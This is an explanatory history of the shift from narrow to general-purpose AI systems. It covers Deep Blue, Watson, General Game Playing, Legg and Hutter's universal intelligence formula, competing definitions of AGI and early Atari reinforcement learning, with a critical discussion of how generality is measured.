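# From narrow to general-purpose AI systems, 1997 to 2026

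## What makes an AI system narrow or general

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is narrow if it performs one task, or a small family of tasks, and its makers would have to rebuild or retrain it before it could do anything else. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was narrow. A general-purpose system performs many distinct tasks without being rebuilt or retrained. For example, the same program can draft a letter, translate it and find the error in a spreadsheet formula. A system can be general-purpose even if it performs these tasks poorly. Between 1997 and 2026, the best-known AI systems went from narrow to general-purpose.

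When John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he meant machines that could think, learn and reason as people do, and he expected quick success, according to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). The work turned out to be far harder, and over the following decades researchers settled for narrow systems, each built to solve one kind of problem. The paper argues that much of the intelligence in a narrow system comes from the programmer who worked out how to solve the problem, and that it is of little help when the problem changes.

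Most leading AI systems since about 2012 have been neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, determine what the network does, and there can be many billions of them. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

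To compare systems, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) call for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system. The choice of group matters because the same system may score above this baseline but below one set by graduate students.

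### Three things "more general" can mean

People call one AI system more general than another for at least three different reasons. Cooking is a convenient way to tell them apart.

Breadth makes an AI system general-purpose. A system has breadth when a single set of weights handles several tasks, much as a cook can use the same training to make bread, soup and curry.

An AI training method can be general even if the systems it produces are narrow. One method may work for a great many tasks, while each training run produces a separate narrow system with its own weights. Similarly, a cookery school can use the same course to train bakers and sushi chefs, but the bakers still can't make sushi. A general method is a real advance for the people who build AI systems, but each resulting product still does only one job for its users.

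Generality can also include the ability to learn new tasks after training has ended. For example, a cook who left school years ago and has never seen an Ethiopian flatbread can make a decent one after reading a recipe and spoiling two. An AI system might learn a new task from instructions or examples in its input, with no change to its weights (in-context learning), or by continuing to adjust its weights as it works.

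A system's breadth is easy to confuse with its ability to learn new tasks later. A system that solves an unusual puzzle may have worked it out, or it may have seen a very similar one in training. Burnell and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep test tasks private, because a system that reproduces solutions it has already seen gives little evidence of general intelligence.

What counts as one system has also become less clear. A modern product wraps the trained network in a harness, software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since developers often don't disclose its inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They admit that, awkwardly, the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their choice seems sensible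 for judging a product, but it can mislead in a history, because a gain in breadth may come from new weights or from new tools around the old ones.

### Breadth and performance

The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the science writer George Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (neural networks that learned to predict the next word of a text), which were general but could barely write a coherent sentence.

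An AI system's performance can improve without its breadth increasing, and vice versa. Making a calculator a thousand times faster does not bring it closer to writing a letter. Similarly, beating radiologists or chess masters shows how well an AI system performs at that task, but not how many other kinds of tasks it can do. The Levels of AGI scale, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, rates performance and breadth separately.

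Language models are slightly harder to classify, because in one respect they are as specialised as a chess program: developers train them at first on the single task of predicting the next word. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that this task is special. Predicting text well takes both grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a system that has acquired both can respond to an open-ended range of requests. Musser points out that people are different, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Whether or not the argument about language is right, the breadth of the training task is a poor guide to the breadth of the trained system, which has to be judged by what it can do.

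### Why counting tasks is treacherous

Counting the tasks a system can do is an imperfect measure of its breadth, because the count depends on how someone drew up the list of tasks.

In the 2010s many researchers tested their systems on a set of 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The games have different rules, pictures and winning strategies, which suggests that they are 57 separate tasks, but every one consists of watching a small screen and using a joystick to raise a score. A list of the main things people do with their minds would probably include playing video games only once, if at all.

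How general a system appears depends on how tasks are counted. Suppose a system masters all 57 games but fails completely at translation, bookkeeping and driving. If each game counts as a task, it succeeds at 57 of 60 tasks, or 95%. If gaming counts as one task, it succeeds at one of four, or 25%. Almost any skill can be divided in this way. If addition, subtraction, square roots, percentages and other arithmetic operations each count as a task, a pocket calculator has a dozen skills.

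Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put this average into symbols. Let f(t) be a system's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and let Q(t) be the weight of that task in the "task environment", with all the weights adding up to 1. For a finite list of tasks, the system's generality is then

generality = sum over all tasks of Q(t) × f(t).

In the invented example, the sum is 95% when Q gives every task a weight of 1/60, and 25% when the games share a total weight of 1/4. The performances f(t) are identical in both sums, so the difference comes entirely from Q, which the evaluator sets by deciding which tasks matter and how finely to divide them.

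### The case for measuring generality and not intelligence

Dhar and colleagues nevertheless want to base AI evaluation on generality rather than intelligence. They object to intelligence partly because neither psychology nor neuroscience has an agreed account of it, and partly on practical grounds. They compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles that many researchers treat as an intelligence test, with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better in the votes, and puzzle scores did not reliably predict performance on practical work such as answering questions or extracting names from documents.

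The weak link between ARC-AGI scores and LMArena votes is suggestive, but it doesn't show that ARC-AGI measures nothing real. LMArena voters may reward a pleasant style, which would explain the weak link. Even so, a buyer who picks a model by its ARC-AGI score may pick the wrong one.

Evaluators tend to make three assumptions together. The first, generality, is that a system should do well across a wide range of tasks. The second, stability, is that some fixed set of tasks can represent all the rest. The third, realism, is that a single underlying property, intelligence, explains good performance. Dhar and colleagues' main argument is that evaluators need generality but can drop the other two.

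In one thought experiment, three engineers each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises the robot across all three sports, and it copes with them all. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single description of it can reconcile what the three sports demand. The example lays out the distinctions clearly, but it is weaker as an argument than it looks. The successful engineer had polo on the list from the start, so the robot's success doesn't show how it would handle sports nobody thought of. Whether one underlying ability can account for performance on many tasks is also an empirical question, which a thought experiment can't settle by stipulating the answer.

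Dhar and colleagues are aware that a bare average won't do. They concede that it "changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks", and they add that two systems with the same average may behave very differently, one failing only at the hardest tasks and the other at trivial ones. Their remedy, which they take from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, is to arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and to plot the average success at each level. This gives a curve, ψ(h). They then calculate how widely the area under the curve spreads around its centre:

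S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success. Their measure of generality is 1/S. A small S is supposed to indicate a system that handles the easier tasks dependably and then tails off cleanly, whereas a large S indicates scattered successes.

Plotting success against difficulty improves on an average because it shows when a system fails at trivial tasks. The single number is harder to defend, because it can fall as a system becomes more capable. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond gets a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond gets about 1.2, although it can do everything the first system can and more. The number would therefore need to be reported with a separate measure of how difficult a task the system can solve. The curve doesn't remove the counting problem either.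 Each point is still an average over the tasks at that level of difficulty, so if the 57 games and the three other tasks were all equally hard, the choice between 95% and 25% would remain.

Learning theory offers another good reason to test a system on many tasks. A score on a finite number of examples only estimates the system's true error, and theorists can bound how far off the estimate might be. Dhar and colleagues state a theorem in which testing across n tasks tightens this bound by a factor of roughly √n, so 16 tasks would cut the margin to about a quarter of what one task allows. However, the guarantee covers new tasks only if they come from the same environment Q.

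The proposal still makes a persuasive case that one can study the breadth of AI systems without first deciding what intelligence is. However, it requires a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", and someone has to decide what the sample should represent.

### Where the term AGI came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but the term has no agreed definition, and people have used it for several purposes since it first appeared.

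The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise relations between military powers. He defined advanced AGI as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. His criterion was whether the systems could replace people, and he explicitly did not require them to be conscious or to resemble the brain.

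Few AI researchers noticed this, and the term entered the field separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalled that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew that title would annoy people, so he emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not thrilled with it but preferred it to "strong AI", partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given that phrase another meaning. He also thought the opposite term, "weak AI", was a rude way to describe a chess player as strong as Deep Blue.

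Accounts differ on when Legg suggested the term. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* credits Goertzel, Legg and their fellow contributor Peter Voss with coining it together in 2002. Goertzel says he did not coin it, however, so Legg's claim seems fairly strong. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the book, published in 2007, and a conference series that began in 2006 gradually spread the term among researchers. The term appealed partly because it echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

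The 2007 volume added a requirement that Gubrud had not spelled out. Besides solving varied problems in varied contexts, AGI systems should be able to learn to solve problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Goertzel never thought that a real system could be completely general. He believed every system would be better at some kinds of problems than at others, so one can only compare how general two systems are.

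Later definitions moved from learning towards results. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which sets a standard of performance as well as breadth and leaves out any task that nobody pays for. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites this definition alongside press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to recognise AGI only when systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. If the reports are right, that test has little to do with generality, since a sufficiently profitable narrow product could pass it. Demis Hassabis, who started the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, has a stricter standard. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* describes his idea of AGI as a system with the full cognitive range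 of the human brain.

Popular use of the term has drifted further. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, or to ask whether a machine is conscious, a question Gubrud had set aside in 1997. Agüera y Arcas himself uses the term much more loosely. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced that AGI had already arrived, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far better from far less reading. Both can be right about the machines, since Agüera y Arcas is talking about the range of things a system does and Bach about how efficiently it learns.

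More testing doesn't easily settle disputes like this. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in a new language model in 2023, the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

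## 1997 to 2011: champion programs for one task, and early attempts at generality

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer from IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In January 2011 Watson, a question-answering system also from IBM, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A team of specialists spent years on each of these narrow systems, and neither system could do the other's task. In the years between, a smaller number of researchers worked directly on generality. Some wrote programs that could play unfamiliar games. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter published a formula that scores any system on how well it performs across every task a computer could present.

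### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each one, then its own replies to those, and so on. No computer can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so the machine stopped at some depth and gave each position there a numerical score. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would pick the move that was best for itself, and played the move with the best guaranteed score.

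A method called alpha-beta search avoids much of this work without changing the result. Suppose the machine has already found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply it examines loses the machine its queen, it can abandon that move at once. The remaining replies only give the opponent more options, so they can't make the move any better for the machine.

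Even with such savings, the number of positions grows enormously with each extra move of look-ahead, so speed mattered a great deal to chess programmers. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, recalls in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran about a thousand times faster. To find out, he designed custom hardware. An earlier chip of his, with 36,000 transistors, could only generate moves. Each Deep Blue chip had more than a million transistors and was a complete chess machine, with its own move generator, scoring circuits and alpha-beta controller. Deep Blue used 480 of these chips. A general-purpose IBM supercomputer searched the first few moves in software and passed the resulting positions to the chips, and the whole machine examined between 100 and 200 million positions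 a second.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) credits the machine's success to a strong emphasis on search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games, as well as its speed. Search extensions made the machine look further along forcing lines, such as a series of checks, where stopping early would give a misleading score. The evaluation function, which scored each position, recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, including weak pawns, exposed kings and well-placed rooks. The team set the values of most of them by hand.

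At the start of a game, Deep Blue could often play without searching. It first looked up the position in an opening book that grandmasters had prepared, and if it found a move there, it played it immediately. Otherwise it consulted an "extended book" of statistics from grandmaster games, and gave moves that many grandmasters had played a bonus in its search. The search could still choose a different move if it found one that opening theory had missed. But when the bonus was unusually large, Deep Blue could play the move without searching and save time for later.

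### What Deep Blue could have done besides chess

The supercomputer that hosted the chips could have run almost any program, and IBM sold the same model for uses unrelated to chess. Alpha-beta search and the techniques for dividing a search among hundreds of processors would also have suited other games, such as draughts, in which two players take turns and both can see the whole position.

Deep Blue's chips had circuits built to generate chess moves and score chess positions, so a draughts machine would have needed new chips. The evaluation function and the contents of both opening books were also no use outside chess. The method of compiling statistics from expert games would work for another game, but only one with a large archive of expert play.

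*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that after even a small change to the rules of chess, Deep Blue would have been useless until people reworked it, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable player. Deep Blue's contribution to the rest of AI was therefore mostly a set of engineering techniques.

### How Watson answered a question

*Jeopardy!* looks like a much broader test than chess. Its clues, phrased as statements, can concern history, science, films, puns or almost anything else. The first contestant to press a buzzer may answer, and a correct response earns money while a wrong one loses it. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) estimated that a machine would need to answer about 70% of the clues, get more than 80% of those answers right, and take roughly three seconds over each. In the nearly 2,000 past games the paper analysed, winners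 typically got to answer 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% of the clues on average and got 92% of those right.

IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years. It ranked among the best in the question-answering contests at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where it answered about 33% of the questions correctly. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it answered 13% correctly. OpenEphyra, developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, answered 45% of a set of TREC questions correctly with the help of live web search, but less than 15% of the *Jeopardy!* questions. The team acknowledges that more tuning would have raised these scores. Still, little of the skill carried over from TREC to *Jeopardy!*, even though both contests consist of factual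 questions in English.

Watson relied on a large store of ordinary text, including encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, which it held locally because the rules of the challenge barred it from using the live web. The team could not solve the problem by building a database of facts for each type of answer, because there were too many types. In a sample of 20,000 clues, they found 2,500 different words for the kind of thing wanted, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Looking up an answer directly in a database worked for fewer than 2% of clues.

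Watson's method, called DeepQA, began by generating many possible answers. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974," Watson analysed the grammar, identified the kind of answer required and ran many different searches over its texts. It then extracted several hundred candidate answers from the results, such as document titles and names in passages. At this stage the right answer only had to be among the candidates, but later stages could not recover it if it was missing. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates.

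Tests that needed little computation then reduced the number of candidates to around 100. Watson put each remaining candidate back into the clue and searched again for supporting evidence. In this case it might retrieve the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 separate programs then scored the evidence in different ways. One that counted shared words would rate Ford and Nixon about equally. Another compared the grammatical relations in the clue and the sentence, identified Nixon as the person pardoned, and scored him higher. Others checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, they could eliminate Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and leave Cervantes.

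Watson next merged different names for the same answer, for example "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". It then combined the scores into a single estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. The team used machine learning to weight the scores, rather than setting the weights by hand. They trained the system on questions with known answers, with different models for different classes of question. Watson pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the top answer was high enough, given the state of the game.

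All this took two hours per question on a single processor, but the engineers cut that to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores. In 2010 Watson attempted 70% of clues with about 85% precision, and it won 64% of its practice games against former contestants. Watson won the match on 14 January 2011 at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York, with Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, in the audience. The match aired on television a month later. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that involved pictures or sound, or that needed special instructions from the host.

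### What Watson could have done besides quizzes

Watson covered a broad range of subjects, but it could only find short answers to factual clues. It couldn't summarise an article or hold a conversation about its answer. Some of its parts served only *Jeopardy!*, including those that handled the show's recurring word puzzles, modelled opposing players and placed bets. The grammatical analysis, the search engines and the software for running hundreds of components in parallel were much easier to reuse.

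The scorers fell in between, and an experiment by Ferrucci and colleagues shows how well they transferred to a different set of questions. In 2008 they gave DeepQA the TREC questions that PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had been designed for. Without changes, it got about 35% right, compared with more than 50% on *Jeopardy!* clues at the time. The researchers then added components from the two older systems and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions. After a few weeks of work, DeepQA scored above 60%, while neither older system reached 50%. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA scored 51% before adaptation and 67% after.

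This is a much better result than anyone could have obtained by moving Deep Blue to another game. DeepQA was a fairly general method for building question-answering systems, but each system still needed its own components, its own sources and a supply of questions with known answers. TREC's factual questions were also similar to those in *Jeopardy!*, so one successful move between them is weak evidence that a harder move would succeed.

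IBM most wanted to move Watson into medicine, but this was harder and went badly. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, then shelved it in 2016 without bringing it into routine use. In 2022 IBM sold much of its health-data business to an investment firm. The MD Anderson case is limited evidence about the technology, because the University of Texas auditors who examined the project looked at contracts and spending, not at the quality of the advice. Still, the quiz machine was a poor starting point for medicine. A trivia clue contains everything a contestant needs and has one short answer that anybody can check, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment has to piece together a patient's history from scattered notes, and experts may disagree about the right choice even afterwards.

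### General Game Playing

In 2005, the main American association for AI research (AAAI) held the first General Game Playing competition, which tested whether a program could play an unfamiliar game given only its rules. Neither IBM machine could do this. Entrants had to write their programs without knowing which games would be played. Each program received the rules only when the match began, and nobody could help it after that. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) presents the contest as a return to more general methods after decades in which games research had produced highly specialised champions.

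The organisers wrote the rules of each game in a formal language based on logic. A description listed the players, the starting position, when a move was legal, how each move changed the position, when the game ended and how many points each player received. In noughts and crosses, for example, one rule was that a player may mark a cell if it is blank and it is that player's turn. A central server sent every program this description and two time limits. In one sample match, a program had 90 seconds to study the rules and 30 seconds for each move. If it failed to reply in time, the server chose an arbitrary legal move for it.

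Some games were mazes for one player, some were contests like chess, and others had both opponents and partners. According to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition*, in 2007 each program played about 80 matches over four rounds before a championship in Vancouver. The winner would receive $10,000 and the chance of an exhibition match against a human.

A general player could easily derive the legal moves from the rules with standard methods of automated logic, then search ahead much as Deep Blue did. It could search the whole of noughts and crosses, which has only about 5,000 positions. In a game as large as chess, it had to stop early and needed a way to score unfinished positions. Deep Blue's designers had spent years on that problem for a single game, while a general player had to solve it by itself in a minute or two.

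Entrants tried two main approaches. In one, the program looked for useful features in the rules. If the rules described something that behaved like a board with pieces, the program could count the pieces or measure their distance from a goal, and check whether a higher count tended to go with better results. This worked well when the rules had a familiar structure.

The alternative was to do without an evaluation function. CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University that won in 2007 and 2008, played large numbers of partly random games from the current position to the end, where the rules supplied the score. It favoured the moves with the best average results and concentrated further trial games on them. This method suits a general player because it requires no knowledge of what a good position looks like. Its weakness is that a move that does well against most replies but loses to one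 precise answer may have a high average until the program has tried that answer many times.

The programs were also slow. They derived each move by logical reasoning from a written description of the game, while Deep Blue had the rules of chess built into its circuits, and any of them would have lost badly to Deep Blue at chess. Reusing experience was also hard. A program was not told the name of the game or the identity of its opponents, so it had to recognise that a situation was the same as one in an earlier match before it could apply what it had learned there.

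The greatest limit was the kind of task. Every game had a finite number of positions, exact rules and a clear final score, and in 2005 every player could see the full state of the game. No game required a program to understand a sentence, interpret a photograph or discover the rules for itself. A good entrant could play many games without being rebuilt, but counting each game as a separate task would overstate the program's breadth, as it would with the Atari games.

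### A score over all possible tasks

A different choice of games might have changed who won the competition. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including every task that a computer could present. They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence, settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

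An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing keys. An environment receives each action and returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, the environment tosses two coins. The agent's action is to guess how many will land heads, and it then observes the coins and earns a reward if it was right. Always guessing one head is the best policy if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count of the results can do better if they are biased. Chess fits the same scheme, with a reward for winning, and in principle so does writing a novel.

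The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
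- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's final score.

K is known as Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas an irregular string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter justify favouring the simple ones with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a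 more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

### A worked example

Suppose only three environments exist: the coin game, a game that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, and chess. The complexity figures here are invented, and the real figure for chess would be much larger. A specialist plays perfect chess but gets no reward in the other two games. A mediocre generalist gets some of the reward in the two simple games and always loses at chess.

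| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternating game | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The generalist scores 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.4 × 1/16, or 0.0875, nearly 90 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and nine times out of ten repeats whatever has worked best.

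However, the generalist in this example wins because of the weights. If the three environments counted equally, the specialist would win by 0.33 to 0.30. Even under Legg and Hutter's own weighting, a different specialist that played only the coin game, and played it perfectly, would score 0.125 and beat the generalist. With infinitely many environments, no agent could score well by mastering a single game, but the formula would still reward success in simple environments most, and it would reward breadth only because there are many of them.

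The formula ranks simple learners in a sensible order. The basic table-keeper fails at the alternating game because it doesn't remember its previous action. A version with a longer memory succeeds, but it fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately, while climbing earns nothing at first and a larger reward on the way down. An agent that adds up the expected rewards of its next two steps will climb. Each improvement lets the agent do well in more environments, so its score rises. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every possible environment and future before it acts, so no computer could run it.

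The score does not depend on how much computing power an agent uses. Several earlier definitions of intelligence had required efficiency, but Legg and Hutter think this is a mistake. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Speed of learning does affect the score, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way.

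### Objections to the formula

Nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given environment. Even one environment's weight may be impossible to establish. Legg and Hutter accept this, but reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although they can't check a sequence for every possible regularity. They run a number of statistical tests and provisionally treat a sequence that passes as random. If they had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could have built a regular sequence that passed them all. The reply is a good defence of the formula as a definition, but it doesn't give developers a score they can calculate.

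The choice of weights is a more serious difficulty. K depends on the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, since one machine can run a program that imitates the other. A few extra bits hardly matter for a trillion-digit string, but in this formula ten bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

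The worked example changes if a new reference machine has chess built in, so that the one-bit program "0" describes chess and every other program is the same as before with a "1" in front. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and the two simple games have weights of 1/16 and 1/32. The specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.044, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

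Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They suggested using only very simple machines and expected the choice among those to make little difference for highly capable agents, but conceded that nobody had found an elegant solution. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote, shows how serious the problem can be. It constructs a set of weights that puts 99.9% on one component and spreads the remaining 0.1% over all the computable environments, yet still meets the formal requirements for a universal weighting. An evaluator could therefore meet those requirements and still favour almost any agent, because choosing a reference machine also decides which tasks matter, though less visibly than choosing the tasks directly.

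*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the formula as a conscientious attempt to define intelligence but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. This doubt is reasonable, because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe when several fit the evidence. It doesn't imply that skill at simple tasks matters more than skill at complicated ones, and an employer or a patient would often value the complicated ones more.

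### Attempts to turn the formula into a test

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness replaced the infinite sum with random sampling. They generated a program by choosing its bits at random, treated it as an environment, let the agent interact with it and recorded the reward. The agent's score, which they called its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, is the average reward over many such trials. The calculation needs no explicit weights because each additional bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs already appear more often.

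Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine. They added an instruction that produces random values, so that environments could be unpredictable. The first number a program outputs is the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next is the observation. Some random programs never finish, and no method can detect all of them in advance, so Legg and Veness discarded any that exceeded 1,000 steps in a single turn. About 90% stayed within the limit. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random averages zero and no agent can gain from environments that give rewards regardless of what it does.

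This lets a computer estimate the score, but the score still depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Veness acknowledge that a language built around lists would produce many environments involving lists, and one built around logic would produce logical puzzles. Ideally, they suggest, the reference machine would resemble the real world, so that each challenge came up as often in the test as it does in life. That would make the scores far more useful but would require a simulation of the world, so they settled for the simple language as a first step.

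José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed a different kind of test in 2010, an "anytime" test that an examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It begins with very simple environments and short time limits, moves to harder and longer ones when the subject succeeds, and returns to easier ones when it fails. Because of the problem of computing K, they measured an environment's complexity by both the length and the running time of its program. The test was meant to work for machines, people, animals and extraterrestrials, without requiring knowledge of any human language or culture.

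*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) tried out early versions of these tests on AI algorithms and people. Legg and Hutter had suggested that human universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory input. A random program offers nothing to see or hear in the ordinary way, and it gives people little chance to use what they know. To avoid favouring human skills, the tests left out most of the tasks for which anyone would want a general-purpose system. François Chollet's 2019 measure made a different trade-off by assuming some of the basic knowledge that people share.

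## 2012 to 2020: one learning method, retrained for each task

Between 2012 and 2020, AI researchers developed learning methods that could master dozens of games with little or no redesign. DeepMind developed most of the best-known methods. Its programs learned Atari games from the screen image, and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against themselves. In nearly every case, the researchers trained a new network for each game, and a network that had learned one game could not play another. The trained systems therefore stayed narrow, even though the methods had become much more general. A few researchers tried to train one network on many tasks at once, with mixed results.

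### Learning from a score

Watson's engineers trained it on questions with known answers. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns without being given the right answers. It tries actions, receives rewards such as points in a game, and gradually shifts towards the actions that lead to more reward.

This is difficult because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. One solution, Q-learning, is to estimate the value of every action. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as it can from then on. After each action, the agent compares its estimate with a target:

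target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" selects the best action a′ available there. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose an agent estimates that moving left is worth 4 points. It moves left, scores 1 point, and reaches a screen where it values the best action at 5. If γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95. The estimate was too low, so training raises it slightly. Over many games, the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect the rewards they led to. The agent also has to act at random sometimes, or it might never discover that an action it rates poorly is good.

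### The Arcade Learning Environment

Researchers needed a varied set of tasks on which to compare such agents. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) proposed Atari 2600 games as a test of general agents. Their software imitates the console, giving the agent a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, accepting one of 18 joystick actions, and usually reporting the change in score as the reward. It can run about 100 times faster than the original machine. The games suited the purpose because they were varied and had interested human players, and because outside companies had written them, so researchers could not design tasks that favoured their own methods.

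Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their agents on five games and then tested them on 50 others, but the agents practised each test game for 5,000 episodes before the scored trials began. From the start, the Atari benchmark therefore tested for a "general agent" only in the sense of a general method, one that would work on new games without further adjustment by its designers. It did not measure whether an agent that had learned *Asterix* would learn *Boxing* any faster.

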